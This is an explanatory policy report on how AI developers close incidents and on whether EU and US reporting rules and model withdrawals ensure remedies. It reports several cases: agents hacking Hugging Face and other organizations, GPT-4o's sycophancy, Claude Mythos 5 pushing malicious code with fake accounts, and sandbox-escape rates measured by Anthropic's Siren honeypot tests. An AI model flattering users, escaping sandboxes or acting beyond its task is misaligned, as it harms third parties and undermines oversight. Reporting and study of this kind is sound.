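Collections that focus on AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf, have similar gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 records and includes a field for remediation, but reports no results from it. For 390 of those records, the sources had no information on whether the safeguards in place had worked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases on how far the agent exceeded its instructions and how much it deceived people, but neither score covers what the developer did afterwards.

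In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though some may have published one since. Several of the companies had released reports on misuse, and Anthropic published the number of accounts it had banned. A count of bans shows that a company is acting against misuse, but not how many victims received help or how many banned people came back. OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans and could quickly return to an earlier model worldwide, as it had done when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

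### Why a developer might close a case early

Deadlines are the best documented pressure. Chen and colleagues report that Microsoft's engineers preferred quick measures because they had little time, while a code fix had to be designed, tested and released. This is sensible during an emergency, when stopping the harm is more urgent than explaining it. But if a company judges its engineers by time to mitigation, the study's measure of speed, they gain nothing on that measure by returning later to find the cause.

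Targets for closing cases would add to this problem. In the Microsoft data, low-severity incidents took the longest to mitigate because engineers often left them unresolved. If a manager limited how old an open case could be, staff could meet the limit most easily by relabeling those incidents as closed. No published evidence shows that any AI developer sets such targets or publishes a closure rate. Police chiefs use clearance rates to ask for money and defend their departments in public. An AI developer has less reason to inflate a closure rate that nobody outside the company sees, though this would change if regulators or customers began asking for it.

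Liability gives a developer reason to avoid writing down what went wrong, because a finding that its safeguard failed could help an injured person sue. Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines can deter companies from reporting voluntarily, and found that few reporting systems in other industries try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. Fear of lawsuits or fines could also lead a developer to mark a case "dismissed" rather than "closed without remedy", to avoid admitting that harm happened and that it did not fully deal with it. But the incentives are mixed, because a developer that knew the cause of an injury and left it alone could be in a worse legal position when the next person was hurt.

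An open case may also bring more paperwork. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute summarizes it, a company that has reported a serious incident must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. A case open for a year would need about 13 updates. The updates give authorities useful information about slow repairs, but the requirement also gives companies a reason to claim early that an incident is resolved.

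Customers push in the other direction when they are affected, because a business that pays for an AI service will complain if the same failure keeps happening. But a person cheated by a stranger who used a chatbot may not know which company made it. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organizations receive more substantial responses than individuals do. Microsoft responded to offensive posts by its chatbot Tay with a blog post, but when an organization was harmed, it opened a formal investigation within a month. A few cases cannot establish a pattern, but developers might plausibly close incidents sooner when the victims have less power to object.

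### Where the comparison fails

Unlike the police, an AI developer is judging its own product, and it may have to pay if it finds itself at fault. It may also be slow to suspect itself. The Decoder reports that in the Hugging Face incident, at least a week passed after the models' first problematic behavior before OpenAI realized that the models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

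METR responded to the incident by asking AI companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would assess, among other things, whether the developer's planned changes would reliably fix the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so nobody could do one for every entry in a log.

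The six-day investigation at OpenAI was much narrower. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog, it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and remediation process. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The public could learn a good deal from their findings about how the models behaved, but not whether OpenAI had corrected the cause.

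Developers investigating their own incidents have an advantage that detectives lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they have the documentation and system access needed to diagnose a fault. The same paper warns that when incident records stay inside the company, outsiders cannot analyze them or hold the developer accountable. So the developer is often best placed to find the cause, but its own word is weak evidence that it has dealt with it.

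The police comparison also fails on what counts as one case. An arrest concerns one offender, who can be in only one place, whereas a faulty model can serve millions of people at once. The fault can recur for every user until somebody corrects it. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained that some systems produce so many similar incidents that the AI Incident Database needed a separate concept, the "variant." Kumar and colleagues count a whole campaign of attacks as one record, however many people it affected, so they caution that their percentages describe records, not victims.

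The choice can change the rates as much as a wrongful dismissal does. Suppose that 10 of the 36 remedied incidents in the invented log were reports of the same fault from ten users. If the developer had logged that fault once, it would have 81 incidents, with 54 closed, including the 27 remedied. The remedied rate would fall from 40% to 33% and the closure rate from 70% to 67%. If the ten reports were instead among the open incidents, logging the fault once would raise the remedied rate to 44% and the closure rate to 78%. A developer could therefore raise both rates by counting remedied incidents by user and open incidents by fault.

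A developer also has more ways to act than a detective does. When a suspect dies, the police can no longer clear the crime by arrest. A developer that cannot reach a misuser can still repair the safeguard he got past and warn or compensate the people he cheated. Obstacles that block every part of a remedy should therefore be rarer for AI developers than obstacles to an arrest are for the police.

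## Would today's AI reporting rules prevent this?

Today's rules would not reliably prevent this. The EU defines when a developer has resolved an incident, but an incident can meet that definition even if nobody repaired the harm. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report the most severe incidents, but those reports contain little more than a date and a summary. The relevant questions for each system are what ends a case and who decides that it has ended.

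### What "resolved" means in the EU Code

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk," which are roughly the most advanced models on the market. Article 55, quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal, requires these companies to track, document and report serious incidents "and possible corrective measures to address them." The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties. Article 55 does not define when an incident ends.

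The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance with the Act by following it. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Non-signatories with a model in this class must still report serious incidents, but they haven't committed to the Code's definition of "resolved."

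The glossary of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, defines an incident as resolved when the company has "adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible," and has adopted measures to assess and mitigate any related systemic risks.

The placement of "if possible" means it qualifies the repair of the harm but not the work on the risk. If a model contributes to someone's death, the company cannot undo that, and the Code doesn't keep the case open forever because of it. But the incident isn't resolved until the company has assessed whether it points to a wider danger and reduced any danger it finds.

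Some allowance of this kind is necessary. Some harms are permanent, as noted in the chapter, so a rule that required full repair would leave every fatal case unresolved. The police have exceptional clearance for a similar reason.

But the police category comes with four conditions, and the Code has no equivalent test for "possible." The company decides what is possible, and the Code does not require it to prove that repair was impossible. The word's scope is also unclear. Suppose someone cheats 500 people with messages written by a chatbot, and the developer can identify 60 of the victims from its records. It might find more by working with banks, at some expense. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether helping the other 440 is impossible or only difficult.

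The Code also has no separate status for a case that ends this way, so "resolved" covers both incidents that the developer remedied and some that it closed without a remedy. In the invented log of 100 reports, all 27 cases closed without a remedy could count as resolved if they were serious incidents and the developer had done some work on the related risks and judged that it could not repair the harm.

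The word "adopted" is weak too. A remedy needs to be checked, but a company can adopt a measure and call the incident resolved before anyone knows whether the measure works. Elsewhere in the chapter, signatories recognize the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards are effective, and they must take serious incidents into account in their regular risk assessments, so they might discover later that a fix failed.

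The duty to work on the risk may also be narrower than it seems, because it covers only systemic risks. The chapter ties these to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, a significant effect on the EU market, and harm that can spread widely. In the invented case of the chatbot that doubled the dose of a heart drug, the two patients' injuries could make the event a serious incident. But an ordinary error about one drug might not involve a systemic risk, so the developer might have little to mitigate. It could then decide that it could do no more for the patients and call the incident resolved without correcting the fault. The AI Office could object that the chapter includes risks to public health and safety among its types of systemic risk, but the wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

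### From the first report to the last

The deadline for the first report depends on what happened, and it runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. It applies even if the company only thinks it reasonably likely that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
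| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The four-weekly updates then run until the company resolves the incident, and the final report is due within 60 days after that.

Suppose a company learns on March 1 that its model contributed to a death. It must report by March 11. If it reports that day, its first two updates are due by April 8 and May 6. If the company then decides on June 1 that it has resolved the incident, the updates stop and the final report is due by July 31.

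The first report must cover the harm, the people affected, the events that led to it, and what the company has done or intends to do, "if anything," in response. It doesn't have to include a root cause analysis. Updates must add that analysis as it becomes available, but only the final report has to be complete. In the example, the AI Office might not receive the full explanation of the cause until two months after the company declared the incident resolved. By then the engineers may have moved on to other work, and any objection from the AI Office would mean reopening the case.

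The sequence also gives companies no way to truthfully close some cases. If a company cannot mitigate a related systemic risk, perhaps because copies of its model are running on other people's computers, the incident stays unresolved and the updates continue indefinitely. This gives the AI Office a record of a continuing problem, which is better than a false closure. But the company can stop filing updates by deciding that a modest measure, such as a warning on its website, counts as mitigation. A separate status for incidents that nobody can resolve would reduce the temptation to do this.

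Still, an AI Office official who reads a good final report could learn far more than a reader of police clearance figures. The report must describe the harm, the response, the inputs and outputs involved, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company must also investigate causes and effects, record what it doesn't yet know, and keep the documentation for at least five years. An official could use this to check whether the response addresses the cause, but the Code doesn't require anyone to do so before the case ends.

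Counting cases from these reports would also be difficult. A company may add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they happen within its reporting deadlines. This saves duplicate work when one fault harms many people, but the number of reports would understate the number of incidents. A company doesn't have to report near misses separately, but it must mention them if they are part of a pattern connected to a serious incident.

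### The Commission's template

The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the form's fields as matching the information the Code requires.

The Code lists nine items of information, and none of them is whether the incident is resolved. The closest are the incident's start and end dates. An end date can show when the harm stopped, which would make the incident contained, but a company might supply that date months before it corrected anything, or might never correct anything.

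act legal remarks that, because companies report in stages, one would expect the template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Even with such a field, "final" would only tell the AI Office that the company considered the incident resolved. It would not distinguish a company that had compensated every victim from one that had decided compensation was impossible.

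### When monitoring stops

The Code separately requires post-market monitoring, which means watching how a model behaves and what effects it has after release. The chapter's glossary defines this monitoring as running from when a company places the model on the market until the model is retired from the market. Under this definition, a company's duty to monitor a model ends when it retires the model.

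The definition of "resolved" makes no exception for retired models, so a company should keep sending updates on an unresolved incident after it retires the model involved. Signatories also commit to looking for serious incidents in police reports, news coverage, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to helping users and other outsiders report them. Some of this work could still turn up harm from a retired model.

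But the company would lose its most direct source of evidence. If the retired chatbot's old answers were still circulating on health forums, or another business was still running a downloaded copy, the company would depend on a journalist or a patient to connect any harm to the chatbot. It must report only incidents that it knows or reasonably suspects are linked to its model, so less monitoring could mean fewer reports even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

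### Incidents that never enter the system

Under the AI Act, the developer makes the first judgment about whether an incident is reportable, so it could avoid reporting one by deciding that it doesn't qualify, without having to close it wrongly. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to one of the harms in the table of deadlines above, although it does not list cybersecurity breaches separately.

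In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* described three cases in which OpenAI had made that judgment. The company reported to the AI Office that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. It also filed no report on RubyGems, an online software registry that independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted in May.

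The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in the registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. If OpenAI is right, the event may well have fallen below the reporting threshold. But the AI Office had no formal report to check this against, and the public learned of the incident from the researchers. Euractiv concluded that OpenAI might be reading the duty rather narrowly, and noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

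It is also uncertain whether the Act covers accidents during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a model escapes from a laboratory test and attacks a real company, one could argue either that the exemption applies or that it doesn't. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

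The AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, can question a company regardless of what the company has chosen to report. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

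In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to press coverage summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The last question comes close to asking whether the companies had corrected the causes. The requests show that an outside authority can challenge a developer's account of an incident, but they followed two incidents that had made headlines worldwide. An ordinary case that a company marked as resolved would be much less likely to attract such attention.

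Several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argued in an open letter, which Uuk describes, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. The Code's lead drafters had recommended in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff. Even a unit of that size could not investigate every incident in depth, but it could check a sample of the cases that companies call resolved.

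### High-risk systems under Article 73

The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 73, the provider of such a system must report serious incidents to the authority that supervises products in the country where the incident happened. The general deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

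After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could interfere with a later evaluation of the cause. This protection is useful because a provider could otherwise change a faulty system in a way that stopped the harm but left nobody able to explain it.

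Article 73 doesn't define "resolved" or require updates at fixed intervals. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Those measures, which come from the EU's general product law, are mainly withdrawing a product, recalling it or restricting its sale. They can stop a dangerous system from hurting more people but do not compensate people it has already hurt.

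In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance and a draft form for these reports (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* that the guidance covers only high-risk systems and leaves out the separate duty for general-purpose models.

The European Commission's form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), offers five types of report: initial, follow-up, combined initial and final, final for a reportable incident, and final for a non-reportable incident. A provider that chooses the last type must explain why it considers the incident non-reportable.

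A non-reportable final report is close to a dismissal in an incident log. The draft form handles this better than the FBI's NIBRS did before it had a code for unfounded reports, because the authority would receive a record of the dismissal and the reason for it. But this works only if the provider files something, and a provider that decides on the first day that an incident isn't reportable has no reason to fill in the form.

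The form records much less about the outcome of reportable incidents. The provider describes the probable root causes and indicates whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether that assessment is still adequate. Another box is for "remedial actions taken subsequent to the incident," but there is no field for whether those actions repaired the harm or whether anyone tested them. A provider that fixed its system and compensated the victims would choose the same type of final report as one that did neither.

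The combined initial and final report is efficient for simple cases, but it lets a provider open and close a case in one document. A provider that does this within days of the incident can hardly know whether a correction lasted.

### Withdrawal as a corrective action

A provider could truthfully write "we withdrew the system" in the box for remedial actions. Withdrawal is a lawful response because Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate.

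This makes sense as product regulation, because a provider should be able to take a dangerous system that is difficult to repair off the market at once, without first finding the fault. But Article 20 covers the system's compliance with the law, not the people it has harmed, so a provider can meet that duty and still leave an incident without a remedy.

The legal meaning of "withdrawal" is also narrower than the everyday one. In the definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces, withdrawal means preventing a system still in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Getting a system back from businesses that already have it, taking it out of service or disabling it is a "recall." A provider could withdraw a system while existing customers kept using it, so withdrawal alone might not even contain the harm.

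### Delayed guidance and delayed duties

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025, but did not publish a draft until late September. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to follow the consultation and to apply from August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have issued the final version by early December 2026, so it could still add a field for the outcome to the form.

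This is less urgent now because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. The EU's member governments gave final approval to the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One of the affected duties requires certain organizations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and Uuk gives its starting date as December 2, 2027. Article 73 depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before then.

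When the reports arrive, they will not cover every harm. Some providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, and for many of their high-risk systems, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. A researcher counting the people these systems had injured would have to combine records from several regulators.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents." California's SB 53 is already in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

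The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Even the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified. Arnold and Llerena note that it injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so the attack arguably met the condition about the test's purpose. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy.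 A developer has to judge all of this to know whether it must report, although the facts it needs may only emerge from an investigation.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

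SB 53 doesn't require a final report or define a resolved incident. A developer meets its reporting duty by filing once, even if it never finds the cause or helps anyone who was hurt. Because the state doesn't record closures, a developer can't inflate its closure rate, which is the abuse seen in police statistics. But California also wouldn't learn from these reports whether a developer had abandoned a case.

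The law provides some indirect pressure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek penalties if they don't follow it. If a company promised in its framework to correct the cause of every incident, California could hold it to that promise. But the company writes the promise itself and can make it vague.

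New York requires a faster report, within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Speed helps an authority respond to an emergency, but a developer is unlikely to know three days after an incident whether it can repair the harm. Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary. They list questions about the Hugging Face attack that such a report would leave unanswered, including whether any of the harm was continuing and what safeguards OpenAI would add before restarting its tests.

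Illinois may turn out to have the strongest check. SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor with access to the incident log could sample closed cases and see what the developer had done about each. Whether this happens will depend on what the audits cover, because an audit that only confirmed that the developer had an incident procedure would reveal little about cases closed without a remedy.

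### Proposals in Congress

Federal law has no equivalent reporting system for AI incidents. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

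According to Transformer, the proposals mainly cover how the government would evaluate and control models, not how a developer closes an incident. The SAFE AI Act would still make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so an injured person could seek compensation in court whatever status the developer had given the case. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see records that regulators don't currently receive.

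### What the public can see

Police clearance rates are misleading partly because they are public and people rely on them. The public has hardly any comparable figures for AI incidents. Neither the EU nor any of the three states appears to have published the number of serious or critical incidents reported under these laws, let alone how they ended. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been.

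The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but it does not require them to publish incident reports. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full account of a security failure could help another attacker, but a yearly count of incidents by outcome would carry much less of that risk.

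The first real test will come in California, where the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. The summary could give the public its first official count of incidents, but it may not show how many were remedied, because developers don't have to report outcomes.

| Rule | What ends a case | Who decides | Separate outcome for cases without a remedy? |
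|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate systemic risk | The company, though the AI Office can question it | No |
| Article 73, with the draft form | A final report | The provider, though a national authority can intervene | No, but non-reportable cases have their own type of final report |
| California SB 53 | Not defined; one report satisfies the reporting duty | Nobody | No |
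| New York RAISE Act | No closing step in the brief report that Arnold and Llerena describe | Nobody identified | None described |
| Illinois SB 315 | No closing step in the brief report that Arnold and Llerena describe | Nobody identified, though independent audits begin in 2028 | None described |

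## Does withdrawing a model resolve the harm it caused?

Withdrawing a model sometimes resolves the harm it caused. Once nobody can run the model, it can't give any more bad answers, and engineers would waste their time patching it. If only one version had the fault, going back to the previous version removes it completely. And if the model did no lasting injury, the developer has nobody to compensate.

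This argument is strong for a model that ran briefly on the developer's own servers and failed because of one identifiable change. It is weaker if the model has already hurt people, if others hold copies of it or have built products on it, or if the developer trains its next model in much the same way.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they proposed. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

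OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release was complete on Friday, April 25, and that by Sunday staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make some answers more likely and others less likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

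OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later called that decision wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior problems block a release even when the numbers looked good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to refine its training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy.

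This account is much fuller than most company statements in the AI Incident Database. The rollback contained the incident within about five days of the first release. But when OpenAI published the longer post on May 2, its explanation of the cause was provisional and it had not yet made most of the changes it promised. That evidence was not enough to truthfully list the case as remedied in an incident log.

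### People the model has already hurt

The steps OpenAI described did not include looking for users whom the update had harmed. Most of ChatGPT's users, then about 500 million a week, probably had no harm to repair. But if someone had stopped taking a medicine because ChatGPT praised the idea, they would not have learned that the praise was worthless just because OpenAI restored the old version.

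OpenAI could have shown everyone who had used the update a notice warning them not to rely on its advice. It could also have searched the conversations from those few days for dangerous answers and contacted the people who received them, although many users would reasonably object to a company reading their chats for this purpose. Developers cannot undo decisions that users have already acted on, but they can often still contact those users.

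Some of the harms that people blame on GPT-4o are permanent. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that months of conversations with GPT-4o contributed to his suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

The boy in that case died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update, so the update can't have caused his death. If his parents are right, GPT-4o was already dangerous to some users. The rollback returned everyone to an earlier version of the same model. Withdrawing the worst version of a model may therefore fix the fault everybody noticed and leave an older fault in place.

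A developer can't undo a death, but it can still compensate the family, preserve the conversation records and correct whatever contributed to the death. It can also end public access to the model but keep a restricted copy, so that a court or an outside investigator can test how the model behaved.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for most of the following year. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had the qualities people liked in it. OpenAI did not mention the sycophancy incident or the lawsuits in the announcement.

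An entry of "model withdrawn" beside old complaints about GPT-4o would therefore be misleading, although nothing suggests that OpenAI made one.

### Copies that other people hold

Gemma is a family of Google models. Anyone can download their weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. In the fall of 2025, Gemma was also available in AI Studio, a Google website where developers try out models. U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn found that when someone asked Gemma whether she had been accused of rape, it produced a made-up accusation with links to fake news articles.

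On October 31, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio "to prevent confusion," VentureBeat reported, but would keep it available through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. According to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended.

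Blackburn objected to Google's response in a follow-up letter to its chief executive, which her office released in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). By her account, Google had said that such fabrications are unavoidable in all large language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. She answered that developers had already exported the weights into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained."

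Blackburn was a party to the dispute and also accused Google of political bias, so she may not have described Google's position fairly. But she was right about containment. Removing Gemma from AI Studio made casual visitors less likely to mistake its answers for facts, but had no effect on copies running on other people's computers.

She also argued that Google knew how to prevent the fault, because Gemini, its flagship model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. This is weak evidence that the fault was correctable. It concerns one question about one person, and a method that works in Google's largest models may not work in a much smaller one that people run without Google's other safeguards.

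Google could still publish a corrected version of a model like Gemma, warn people on the download page, write to the developers it knows are using the old version, and state publicly that the accusations were false. It can't delete or change copies on other people's machines, although it created that obstacle by releasing the weights. The obstacle should excuse only the part of the remedy it blocks, which here is replacing those copies.

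### Products built on the model

A model can also stay in use after it is withdrawn, even if the weights never leave the developer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it in the API, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so products that other companies had built on it could continue. Users could therefore have gone on talking to GPT-4o through another company's app without knowing it. The April 2025 update was a change to ChatGPT, so the faulty version didn't necessarily survive in those products.

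There are good reasons to withdraw a model gradually, including the damage a sudden shutdown can do. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business customers whose work depends on an older model can keep using selected ones for a limited time. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, several people complained that Gemma 3 had stopped working in the API from one day to the next, and one wrote that the models had often done their tasks perfectly. A few forum posts can't show how many products broke or whether Google removed the models on purpose, but it is easy to believe that losing access disrupted those users' work.

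A developer has much more control over an API than over downloaded weights. It can switch the model off, move customers to a corrected version and write to every account holder. But it usually can't contact its customers' users, because it doesn't know who they are.

Withdrawing a model doesn't correct answers that customers have already saved. If a clinic's software copied a wrong dose from a chatbot into 200 patient records, the dose would stay in those records after the developer switched the chatbot off. The developer could tell the clinic which dates and drugs to check, but only the clinic could correct the records. In a case like this, the incident log should record which customers the developer warned and which of them confirmed that they had acted. Without those confirmations, the developer doesn't know whether patients are still taking the wrong dose.

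### The same fault in a successor

If the fault came from the way a developer trains its models, withdrawing one model leaves the cause in place. The next model may have the same fault, or a milder form that takes longer to notice.

OpenAI suspected that users' approval had helped make the April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic. When it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred the model's warmth had "directly shaped" its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Listening to customers about style is different from training a model on their thumbs-up ratings, and a warm model isn't necessarily dishonest. But both practices respond to what users enjoy, so the developer should run the same sycophancy test on the old and new models.

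Anthropic has published a comparison of this kind for a different fault. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

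In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer had no connection to the test, then used fake accounts to push for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the developer never approved the code and that AISI found no real harm. Under the definition used here, the incident was at least a near miss.

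Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 that November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the company's tests of how the models behave in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, that had been weakened to leave a way out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

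*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, explains how the company runs such tests. Siren gives a model a routine task and places something useful for that task outside the sandbox. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency or tell the model to search for something, but they never authorize it to use anything outside the sandbox. The models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's commercial products, so a better result should reflect the model itself and not a filter around it.

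This is good evidence of a correction because Anthropic measured the same behavior in the old and new models, across many situations, and the difference is far too large to be chance. A low rate from testing only Mythos 5.2 would have been much weaker evidence.

However, the size of the improvement depends on what Anthropic counts as the fault. Yang's narrower measure covers only cases where the model used outside resources without reasonable authorization. That rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. By this measure, Anthropic has nearly eliminated the fault in these tests. But those newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, so the fault is still common if it includes any crossing of the boundary.

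Mythos 5.1 shows how a fault can persist in a successor. An outside testing partner saw it exploit a sandbox weakness to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it. The company also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, so a developer can't assume a newer model is better in every respect.

Anthropic also doesn't fully know why the newer models improved. According to Yang, its researchers think examples of good behavior and training exercises about respecting boundaries may have helped, but other factors remain unclear. A developer that doesn't know which change worked could accidentally undo it in the next model. Developers should therefore repeat the test on every model before release, as Anthropic now does with Siren.

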